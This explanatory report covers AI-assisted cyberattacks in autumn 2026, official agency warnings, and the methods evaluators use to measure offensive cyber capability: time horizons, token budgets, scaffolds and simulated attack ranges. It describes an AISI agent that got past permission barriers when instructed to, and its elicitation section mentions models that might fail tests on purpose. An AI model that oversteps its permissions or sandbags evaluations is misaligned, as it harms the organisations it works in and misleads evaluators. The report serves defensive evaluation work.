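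The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have issued joint guidance on the risks of agentic AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, a British summary of the guidance warns that agents can behave unpredictably or have excessively broad access to systems and data, and that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. Incidents involving AISI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have already made this a practical concern.

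A company can reduce the risk by giving its agent less access. Unlike an intruder, who hides, the agent works under an account that the company controls, and the company can log everything it does. Limiting access would have prevented the problem with the backup if nobody had left the password unsecured.

However, limiting an agent's permissions works only if the barriers between accounts hold. AISI's engineers had built such barriers into their research platform. When they gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to reach information it should not have been able to read, it succeeded. The agent was following instructions, so the exercise doesn't measure how often agents overstep their permissions on their own. It does show that a capable agent that overstepped might reach more than its owner thought its permissions allowed.

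### If the flaws are old, is AI the problem?

The objection security professionals raise most readily is that neglected security is the cause of the trouble, and that AI is a distraction because attackers rarely need anything clever. In 2024 the NCSC noted that most ransomware incidents came from poor basic security rather than sophisticated techniques. It reached much the same conclusion about the AI attacks of autumn 2026, finding that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, that the tools the agents ran gave attackers nothing they didn't already have, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything.

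An organisation worried about ARTEX should install its updates, remove old accounts and take forgotten systems off the internet before it buys any product marketed as AI.

Many organisations have a forgotten access key or an unprotected service somewhere. For years these were fairly safe, mainly because nobody had time to look for them. The NCSC now warns that a weakness which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". NCSC head Richard Horne says in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the danger comes from vulnerabilities that people have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit on a vast scale. Automation makes the most difference with old flaws like these, so their age doesn't mean that AI adds little risk.

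The NCSC had forecast this in 2025, judging it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and that attacks on systems without the latest security fixes would increase.

Preventable attacks may still succeed, because fixing old systems takes skilled labour too, and most organisations can't add skilled staff as easily as an attacker can start another agent. However, if good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks, they are not evidence that a well-defended organisation was in much more danger than before.

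### The warnings of autumn 2026

Four sets of official statements and figures are relevant to how much of the recent increase in attacks is due to AI, and they differ a lot in the conclusions they can support.

The most specific account of what changed is the UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, which reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the attacks to AI because organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, scaffolds originally built for authorised testing. It named ARTEX as the most common. The NCSC found these frameworks faster, cheaper, more thorough in their searches and quicker to learn from failure than people working without them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused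 downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people.

The statement about a marked rise gave no figure. Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in the flaws that software makers were finding, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements may be compatible, because the earlier one compared exploitation with newly found flaws, while the attacks in the later one used old weaknesses. Or the agency's view may have changed as more reports came in during the autumn.

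In Japan, companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. According to preliminary figures in Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold, from about ten reports in September to 52 in early October.

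Such a jump is unlikely to be noise, but the evidence that AI caused it is weak. Nippon.com writes that AI tools are thought to be behind many of the breaches but gives no evidence from any of them, and Xinhua's report doesn't mention AI. The timing is consistent with AI involvement, because ARTEX appeared in July, the same month the monthly figures passed 200, but it is also consistent with other explanations. A single attack on a cloud provider can affect many customers, each of which has to file a report, so 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. Companies also report breaches after discovering them, so some of the intrusions may be older. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. Japan's data show a sharp change in October, but it will take investigations of individual breaches to establish how much of it was due to AI.

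The American warnings, by contrast, make a firm attribution but give no figures. On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had been using AI agents against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI in general and does not imply greater-than-human ability.) The bureau drew on its own investigations and on reports it had received to help organisations tell ARTEX from other AI tools, but it named no victims.

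CISA went a little further the same week, disclosing that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. But as The Hacker News points out, the agency did not distinguish attempts from break-ins. CISA agreed with the NCSC that the tools changed the speed of attacks but not the techniques. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs, as they had in the 2025 espionage campaign.

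Not every recent failure belongs on this list. Skinner notes that the FBI's warning came weeks after widespread outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

The British and American reports are good evidence for the premises about scale and speed, since both agencies have seen the tools in use and describe the same effect. But we can't calculate from either report how many extra break-ins AI has caused. An agency would have to publish the number of incidents with and without agents, and how many of each succeeded.

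The NCSC's 1 December statement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is based on a laboratory result, not on observed attacks. AISI found that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range, with their safeguards off and no security team there to stop them. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some share of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's recommended standards. It expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

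Together, this and the report of 24 November are more worrying than either document alone. The autumn attackers did well with cheap models and old flaws, but the models in AISI's test could do considerably more, even against a network that followed much of the advice that would have stopped those attackers. The NCSC expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027, and it tells organisations that any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

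### Defenders have the same tools

Apart from the wish to do harm, the five premises also apply to defenders. Defenders can copy agents too, and they have some advantages because they can read their own source code and test it without hiding. If they search first, they can fix flaws before an attacker finds them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists three uses for AI in defence: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

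AISI's two-week search of its own cloud systems is a useful test of the first of these. The engineers worked on a staging copy of their research platform with the same defences but no real data. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, and tried three methods.

The simplest method was to have a coding agent read the source code and report problems. This produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", but many were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices. Sorting the real problems from the rest required the most experienced engineers, so this method took the most human time.

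The team also let an agent probe the staging systems autonomously, and separately had a security researcher direct a model and approve each action. Both approaches found the same misconfiguration in the barriers between users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in model usage, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the problem.

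£1,000 is cheap for finding a serious flaw, but it covers only the tokens. AISI doesn't price the time of its engineering, security and cyber teams, which probably cost more. It also didn't have human testers search the same systems for two weeks, so we can't tell how much the AI added to what skilled testers would have found. Few organisations have staff like AISI's, and a small company that received the same "critical" findings might not know which ones to ignore.

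Project Glasswing, which gave defenders Claude Mythos Preview, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* credits the model with finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including in major operating systems. This goes far beyond anything found in AISI's exercise, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

There are signs that developers are also fixing vulnerabilities faster. Horne said in November that major technology companies were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He didn't say how many of those fixes came from Glasswing, or from AI at all, so the figures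 are better evidence of a general trend than of Glasswing's success.

Organisations then have to install all those fixes, and Whitehouse has told them to prepare for a "patch wave" of updates across all their systems. A large software company can use AI to find a flaw, write the repair and publish it within days, but its customers may need weeks to test the update and take their systems offline to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repair to work out what the flaw was. Searching for flaws before attackers do therefore mainly helps organisations that can update quickly. The NCSC now wants updates to internet-connected systems installed within hours.

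## Measuring capability by task length and computing budget

A score on a set of hacking tasks depends on which tasks the testers chose. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 73% of the flaws on the Illinois group's test websites. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 100% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic used. The tasks were different, so comparing these percentages doesn't show how much harder a job the newer model can do. Researchers often put such results on one scale by converting them into a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour.

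Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced task length as a measure of AI capability on software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and AISI and others have since applied it to cybersecurity. A number of hours is easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, but it depends on whom the testers timed, how many tokens the model could use and what software they put around it.

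### From test runs to a time horizon

The calculation has five steps:

1. Testers collect tasks of very different lengths, each with an automatic check for success.
2. They work out how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing people or by asking an expert for an estimate.
3. They run the model several times on each task, without human help, and record each run as a success or a failure.
4. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.
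5. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, 80% or another success rate.

The curve is usually logistic. Let $p(t)$ be the model's chance of success at tasks that take a person $t$ minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original version as

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, $\alpha$ is the log-odds for a one-minute task, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for the time at which the success rate equals $q$ gives the horizon:

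$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

In an invented example, a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 1 each time the task length doubles.

| Time the task takes an expert | Log-odds of success | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 27% |
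| 4 hours | −2 | 12% |

If a model's 50% horizon is one hour and its log-odds of success fall by 1 each time task length doubles, its 80% horizon is about 23 minutes. This is because a success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and $60/2^{1.39}$ is about 23. If the log-odds fell by only 0.5 per doubling, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how long a task they can complete reliably.

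AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks that resemble those in AISI's narrow suite, which are self-contained CTF-style tasks in skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

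The 16 minutes is the expert's time. The method does not measure how long the model takes, which could be two minutes or two hours. The figure also does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 could do 80% of everything an expert does in 16 minutes. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

### Whose time counts

Errors in the human times cause errors in the horizon. If testers overestimate the time people need for every task by a factor of two, every horizon doubles, even though the models' performance is the same.

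METR typically has about four software engineers attempt each task and combines the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean (for two people, the square root of the product of their times), which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. Counting only the successes can make a hard task look short. Suppose two of four engineers each finish in an hour and the other two give up after a day. If the testers accept the two successes, they record the task as one hour long. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

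The cyber data are thinner. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has just a few human timings for them, even though these tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

Testers also have to decide who counts as an expert. At a hacking competition, they can use the times of the top few teams or of a much larger group. Including slower teams makes the same challenges appear longer. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) shows that the estimate of the AI's horizon changes with the share of human teams treated as experts.

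This problem affected *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), one of the first studies of cyber horizons. Peters relied mainly on Cybench's human times, which come from the first team to solve each task, to estimate how long other CTF tasks take. Peters later agreed that this could be a major reason why the cyber horizons were so much lower than METR's for software.

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes in that study. The follow-up post *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed further weaknesses: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions.

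Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, then sought task times from professionals, offering them short-term paid work on tasks matched to their skills (*Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*). Ten took part, and the study covered 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

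Timings from professionals are clearly better than guesses, but only ten people provided them. METR typically arranges four attempts per task. For 291 tasks, that would have required about 116 attempts from each person, some lasting hours, so many tasks probably had fewer than four timings, or none.

Lyptus's three hours and AISI's 16 minutes also can't be compared directly to show that the newer models are eleven times better, because AISI requires 80% success and Lyptus 50%. On the invented curve above, a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, so changing the threshold alone would remove more than half of the apparent length. The two figures also come from different tasks and different people.

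### How well one curve fits

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's software tasks by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

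Cyber tasks may not have the same flat stretch. However, AISI also fits a logistic curve, and its reported 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 falls in the middle of that range, so the check would be worth repeating on AISI's data.

Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that benchmark scores may rank models well without showing how many times better one is than another, because a small increase in score can hide a huge increase in real ability. Human hours were meant to solve this by giving the scale a familiar unit, but the flat stretch shows that they solve it only partly, since a tenfold increase in hours means different things at different points on the scale.

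At any given task length, a model tends to solve some tasks nearly always and fail others nearly always, so a 50% success rate usually doesn't mean an even chance on each task. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If every run were an independent draw with the probability that the standard curve predicts, this would happen about 60% of the time. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an organisation under attack, which depends on whether the organisation's particular weakness is one that the model handles well.

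The curve also does not show how the risk of failure changes *during* a long task. A model that reliably finishes one-hour tasks may not reliably get through the first hour of a ten-hour task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch on a controlled task. The paper also lists ways in which estimates from repeated runs can go wrong, including errors in the human completion times and the filtering of tasks by outcome. For example, if testers drop every task that no model has solved, the models look better than they are.

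### When models solve everything

To measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks long enough for the rate to fall that far. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks in every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Under the same limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so these results can't show whether a model that completes them all has a horizon of 13 hours or several weeks.

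AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that time horizons "become impossible to calculate". It keeps the limit and a simple scaffold partly so that the models' performance stays within the range its tasks can measure. These restrictions allow fair comparison between models but understate what each can do.

METR faced a similar limit with software tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used to estimate its original time horizons took people eight hours or less.

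Testers could also demand higher reliability, such as a 99% horizon, but this would require many runs. Five successes in five attempts at a task are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 99% would take about 300 attempts without a failure.

The more direct remedy is to use harder tests. AISI now tests the strongest models on simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest one. These networks take much longer to build than puzzles, and AISI has too few of them to fit a time horizon.

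### What a larger token budget buys

A token budget is the amount of text an agent may read and write, including its reasoning, before the testers stop the run. For years a bigger budget made little difference, because agents soon lost track of what they had done or repeated the same mistakes. AISI and Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this changed around November 2025. They found that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

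If that share refers to the 71 tasks in AISI's CTF suite, it is about six tasks. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded all of them as beyond the models' ability.

AISI found that the success rate $S$ rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget $B$:

$$S(B) \approx a + b \log_2 B$$

Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$, to the success rate until it gets close to 100%. AISI gives a hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The model gains 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%, so the last 20 points would require about 12 times as many tokens as the first 30.

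*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on the 71 CTF tasks to see where the curves flatten, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten curves were still rising at the limit, but a curve counted as rising if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which for most purposes is close to flat. The models had therefore not quite reached their ceilings at 50 million tokens, but the result doesn't show that they would improve much with more.

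The effect on time horizons is large:

| Model | Success rate | Horizon with a smaller budget | Horizon with a larger budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million) | The Decoder |
| One recent frontier model | 80% | About 40 minutes (2.5 million) | About 4 hours (50 million) | AISI's *More compute, more capability* |
| The frontier as a whole | 80% | About 2 hours (2.5 million) | About 14 hours (50 million) | AISI |

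Two people using different token budgets could correctly report horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours for the same generation of models. The budget also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation beyond the data unless AISI has added longer tasks since it published its capped results, when the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. AISI used a penalised logistic fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task. In that case, the answer depends partly on the strength of the penalty. It would be safer to read the result as "more than the suite can measure" than as exactly 14 hours.

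If a fixed token budget is too low, it cuts off the longest tasks first and makes the agent's time horizon look shorter than it is. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Even these runs needed more tokens on tasks that would take a person longer.

It is less clear how steeply the need for tokens rises with task length. AISI describes a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, in work it labels as forthcoming. With an exponent of $k$, a task that takes a person $r$ times as long needs $r^k$ times as many tokens. An exponent of 1 would therefore mean that an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI also writes that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, and a thousandfold rise would require an exponent of about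 1.7. The two statements may be compatible, because "thousands" and "millions" are loose and tasks vary widely. Until AISI publishes the fit, though, it would be unwise to use the exponent to predict how many tokens a longer attack would need.

Extra tokens and newer models can improve a score in several ways. McFadyen and colleagues separate *reach* (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five runs), *reliability* (how often it solves those tasks) and *efficiency* (how few tokens it needs to solve them). On the CTF tasks, newer models improved on all three, and most of their gains in reach and reliability came on the harder tasks.

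The distinction matters to defenders because greater reach exposes systems that were safe before, while greater efficiency makes attacks on already vulnerable systems cheaper. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, according to results that AISI has not yet published in full.

### What a success costs

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. An intruder pursuing a single valuable target could easily afford the high end of the curve. The low end matters more for attackers who have little money or want to attack thousands of targets at once.

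Irregular has proposed *cost per success* as a measure of whether an attack is worth attempting. It is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, an agent attempts one task ten times. With a limit of $2 per run, one run succeeds and the total cost is about $20, so the cost per success is also about $20. With a limit of $5, five runs succeed for a total of $20 and five fail at $5 each, which lowers the cost per success to $9. With a limit of $20, a sixth run succeeds at a cost of $10 and the other four fail at $20 each, which raises the cost per success to about $18. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their data on difficult challenges. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible would choose the limit with the lowest cost per success. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should set a much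 higher limit.

In a 2026 note, METR suggests comparing people and agents at equal expense. Agents often do better on small budgets, while people do better when the budget covers days of work. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest sum at which the agent still does at least as well as a person given the same sum. This measure uses the whole curve of performance against spending rather than one point on it. It stops working once agents do better at every level of spending, because the curves no longer cross. Testers can still calculate how many times cheaper the agent is than a person for the same result, and that ratio may remain useful as a measure of hacking skill for longer than the time horizon.

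METR's note also describes a problem with how testers draw these curves. They often take one long run and record how far the agent had got after each million tokens. But an agent told it has only a million tokens may work differently, just as a person with an hour wouldn't start on a week-long plan. The low end of such a curve can therefore understate what an agent can do with a small budget.

### One long attempt or many short ones

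An evaluator with 50 million tokens can use them serially, in one long run, or in parallel, for example in ten runs of 5 million each. A long run gives the agent time to explore, notice its mistakes and build on what it has found. With several shorter runs, one bad early decision spoils only one attempt.

Whether ten short runs are better than one long run depends on the task. If a 5-million-token run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, at least one of ten succeeds about 65% of the time. That figure is optimistic, since METR's data showed that runs by one model on one task tend to succeed or fail together. If the task needs at least 20 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail, and only the long run has any chance.

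McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Splitting the maximum budget into ten runs raised the average score on all five, by 28 points on a set of medical questions but by fewer than 3 on a set of advanced mathematics problems and on one of two software benchmarks. On tasks where an agent runs commands and changes files in a persistent environment, ten short runs did better than one long run only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models gained less from splitting, and it lowered the scores of three of them on the mathematics problems.

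They didn't make this comparison for the CTF tasks. An agent attacking a system also works in a persistent environment, so one long run is probably the better use of tokens there too, at least until the agent gets stuck.

Parallel attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. This is easy when the goal is to capture a flag, and often easy when it is to steal a password.

### Getting the best out of a model

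Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model. It includes choosing the budget, tools and instructions, and reading failed runs to see what went wrong. Without it, evaluators can easily mistake a poor set-up for a weak model.

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts of early agents, built on nine models, attempting the institute's 71 CTF tasks. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, stating in some form in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved with the information available. Two made a tool call in fewer than half of their turns, though the instructions required one in every turn.

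All of these count as failures in a pass rate, but they call for different responses. A refusal may disappear when the developer switches off the safeguards. An agent that stops early may continue if the scaffold prompts it to, and one that does not use its tools may need only a clearer prompt. Sometimes the task itself has a bug. A model might also fail on purpose, which needs a different kind of test. None of these failures is good evidence that the model lacks the skill. Success is much firmer evidence that it has the skill, provided the agent did not find the answer by a shortcut.

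Evaluators can rarely be sure that they have tried hard enough to elicit a model's full capability. In the competition described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, the team using CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold. Another participant spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and adjusting prompts for particular kinds of challenge. An evaluator testing a new model shortly before release may not have 500 hours. After release, anyone with access can keep improving the scaffold for as long as the model is in use.

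The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the scaffold. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than 50 million tokens. AISI's agents reached that budget with the help of *compaction*, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Without something like it, the agent would run out of room or lose its earlier discoveries, and the extra tokens would help little. AISI therefore can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. But it found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the models account for at least part of the gain.

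### Should testers rate the model or the system?

The most striking evidence for rating whole systems comes from a Booz Allen test of 18 models against a defended corporate network. Each model had an attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools or further scaffold. Claude Mythos ranked first with 80 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th with 13. The firm then connected Claude Sonnet to an attack harness, a scaffold designed for intrusions, and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos.

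The harness alone is unlikely to have closed the 67-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos, although The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes it that way. Booz Allen's index averages two scores, one for finding flaws in compiled software and one for how far a model gets through an intrusion. Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for intrusion. Even if the harness had raised its intrusion score to 100, its overall score would have been only 50. To match Mythos's 80, it would also have needed to become good at finding flaws.

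Booz Allen's own explanation covers only intrusion. Most models stalled just short of taking over the network, and a fairly simple scaffold (supporting software) was enough to get less capable models past that point. A good scaffold can therefore probably make up for weakness in carrying out a long attack, but it is much less certain that it can make up for weakness in discovering something new.

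The index also calls for caution because, as The Next Web points out, Booz Allen published it alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so the company gains if readers find the threat alarming. An updated edition has since changed the ranking, adding newer models and replacing some of the original results.

Still, other work supports the general point. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* tested ten models on 200 CTF challenges, using a multi-agent scaffold and a machine with more than 100 security tools, and found that the choice of model and the tools in the environment were the main influences on performance. This is compatible with AISI's finding that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds has shrunk, because AISI compared them with a minimal scaffold on ordinary software tasks. Booz Allen started with a barer setup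 than most agents have in real use, which leaves more room for a harness to help.

No one can test a model entirely by itself, because something has to run its commands. A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested either. For example, AISI received two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. Which system to test depends on the decision at hand. A company about to install an agent should test that agent with the tools and permissions it will have. A researcher comparing generations of models needs to give them all the same scaffold and budgets, even if this understates what each model can do.

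A government or laboratory deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to estimate what the model could do with the best scaffold an outsider could plausibly build and the largest budget an attacker would plausibly pay for. A low score from a bare model with 2.5 million tokens is weak reassurance, because users can add a scaffold and use more tokens. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, since the developer can't withdraw them if someone later builds a much better scaffold. Booz Allen had not tested open-weight models with optimised harnesses when it published its ranking, though it thought that fully capable combinations probably already existed.

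## Complete attacks on simulated networks

Time horizons for hacking are mostly measured on self-contained puzzles. An intruder in a company's network, however, has to move between machines, remember what each password opens, and recover when something breaks. To test these skills, evaluators put an agent in a cyber range, a simulated network, and give it one goal. Two OpenAI models have solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, but a setup error gave them a way inside.

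### Why linking steps is a separate ability

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

An agent that would look excellent on a set of puzzles would therefore fail at four attacks out of five. Small changes in reliability have a large effect on this result. The agent would complete 3% of attacks at 90% reliability per step and 72% at 99%.

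Real agents can do better than this because they can retry failed steps. If an agent gets a second, independent try at every step it fails, its success rate per step rises to 99.75% and its chance of finishing to 92%. These figures are optimistic because METR's data showed that repeated runs on the same task usually have the same outcome. A second try can fix a mistyped command, but an agent that lacks the skill for a step has to find a way around it, which is impossible in a range with only one route.

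Agents can also do worse than the formula predicts, because one mistake can spoil the steps after it. An agent that records the wrong password may spend hours trying it on other machines. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the company's own test of long attacks, lists several such failures, in which the agent loses track of what it learned earlier, takes the wrong branch or follows a plan that leads to a dead end. Irregular writes that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks or correct their own errors. It gives no figures for this, but AISI's ranges measure how far an agent gets.

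### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security company SpecterOps, includes a testimonial in which AISI credits the company with designing and building both ranges. AISI explains that experts arrange machines, services and vulnerabilities into a sequence that starts where the attacker first gets access to the network. Because the designers know the route, they can score an agent by how many steps it completes, even if it never reaches the end.

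In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each generation did better than the one before. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased that number by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no technical skill to get this improvement.

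Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in the results AISI published in April 2026, which used budgets of up to 100 million tokens. For this model, ten times as many tokens added about six steps. If that trend continued, completing the other 16 steps would take about 38 billion tokens. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so one complete attack would cost more than $30,000. The trend might not hold that far, but the calculation shows how expensive it can be to make up for a weaker model with more tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, did so in 3 of 10 attempts with no more than 100 million tokens each.

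The average number of steps completed can make a model look closer to finishing than it is, because the steps are not equally hard. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert roughly 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would therefore take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed steps.

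The averages also don't show how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the newer model's advantage came from the three runs it finished.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. For GPT-5.5, gentic.news reports 2 of 10. These differences are too small to rank the models with confidence. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%.

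The later Mythos version also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. In the seven-model study, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps and never completed more than three. A short range can evidently be harder than a long one, so step counts are useful only for comparing models on the same range.

By the summer, The Last Ones was close to saturated, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing it. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost roughly $46 for a 100-million-token run, compared with $85 for Opus. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. These prices are per attempt, whether or not the model completes the attack.

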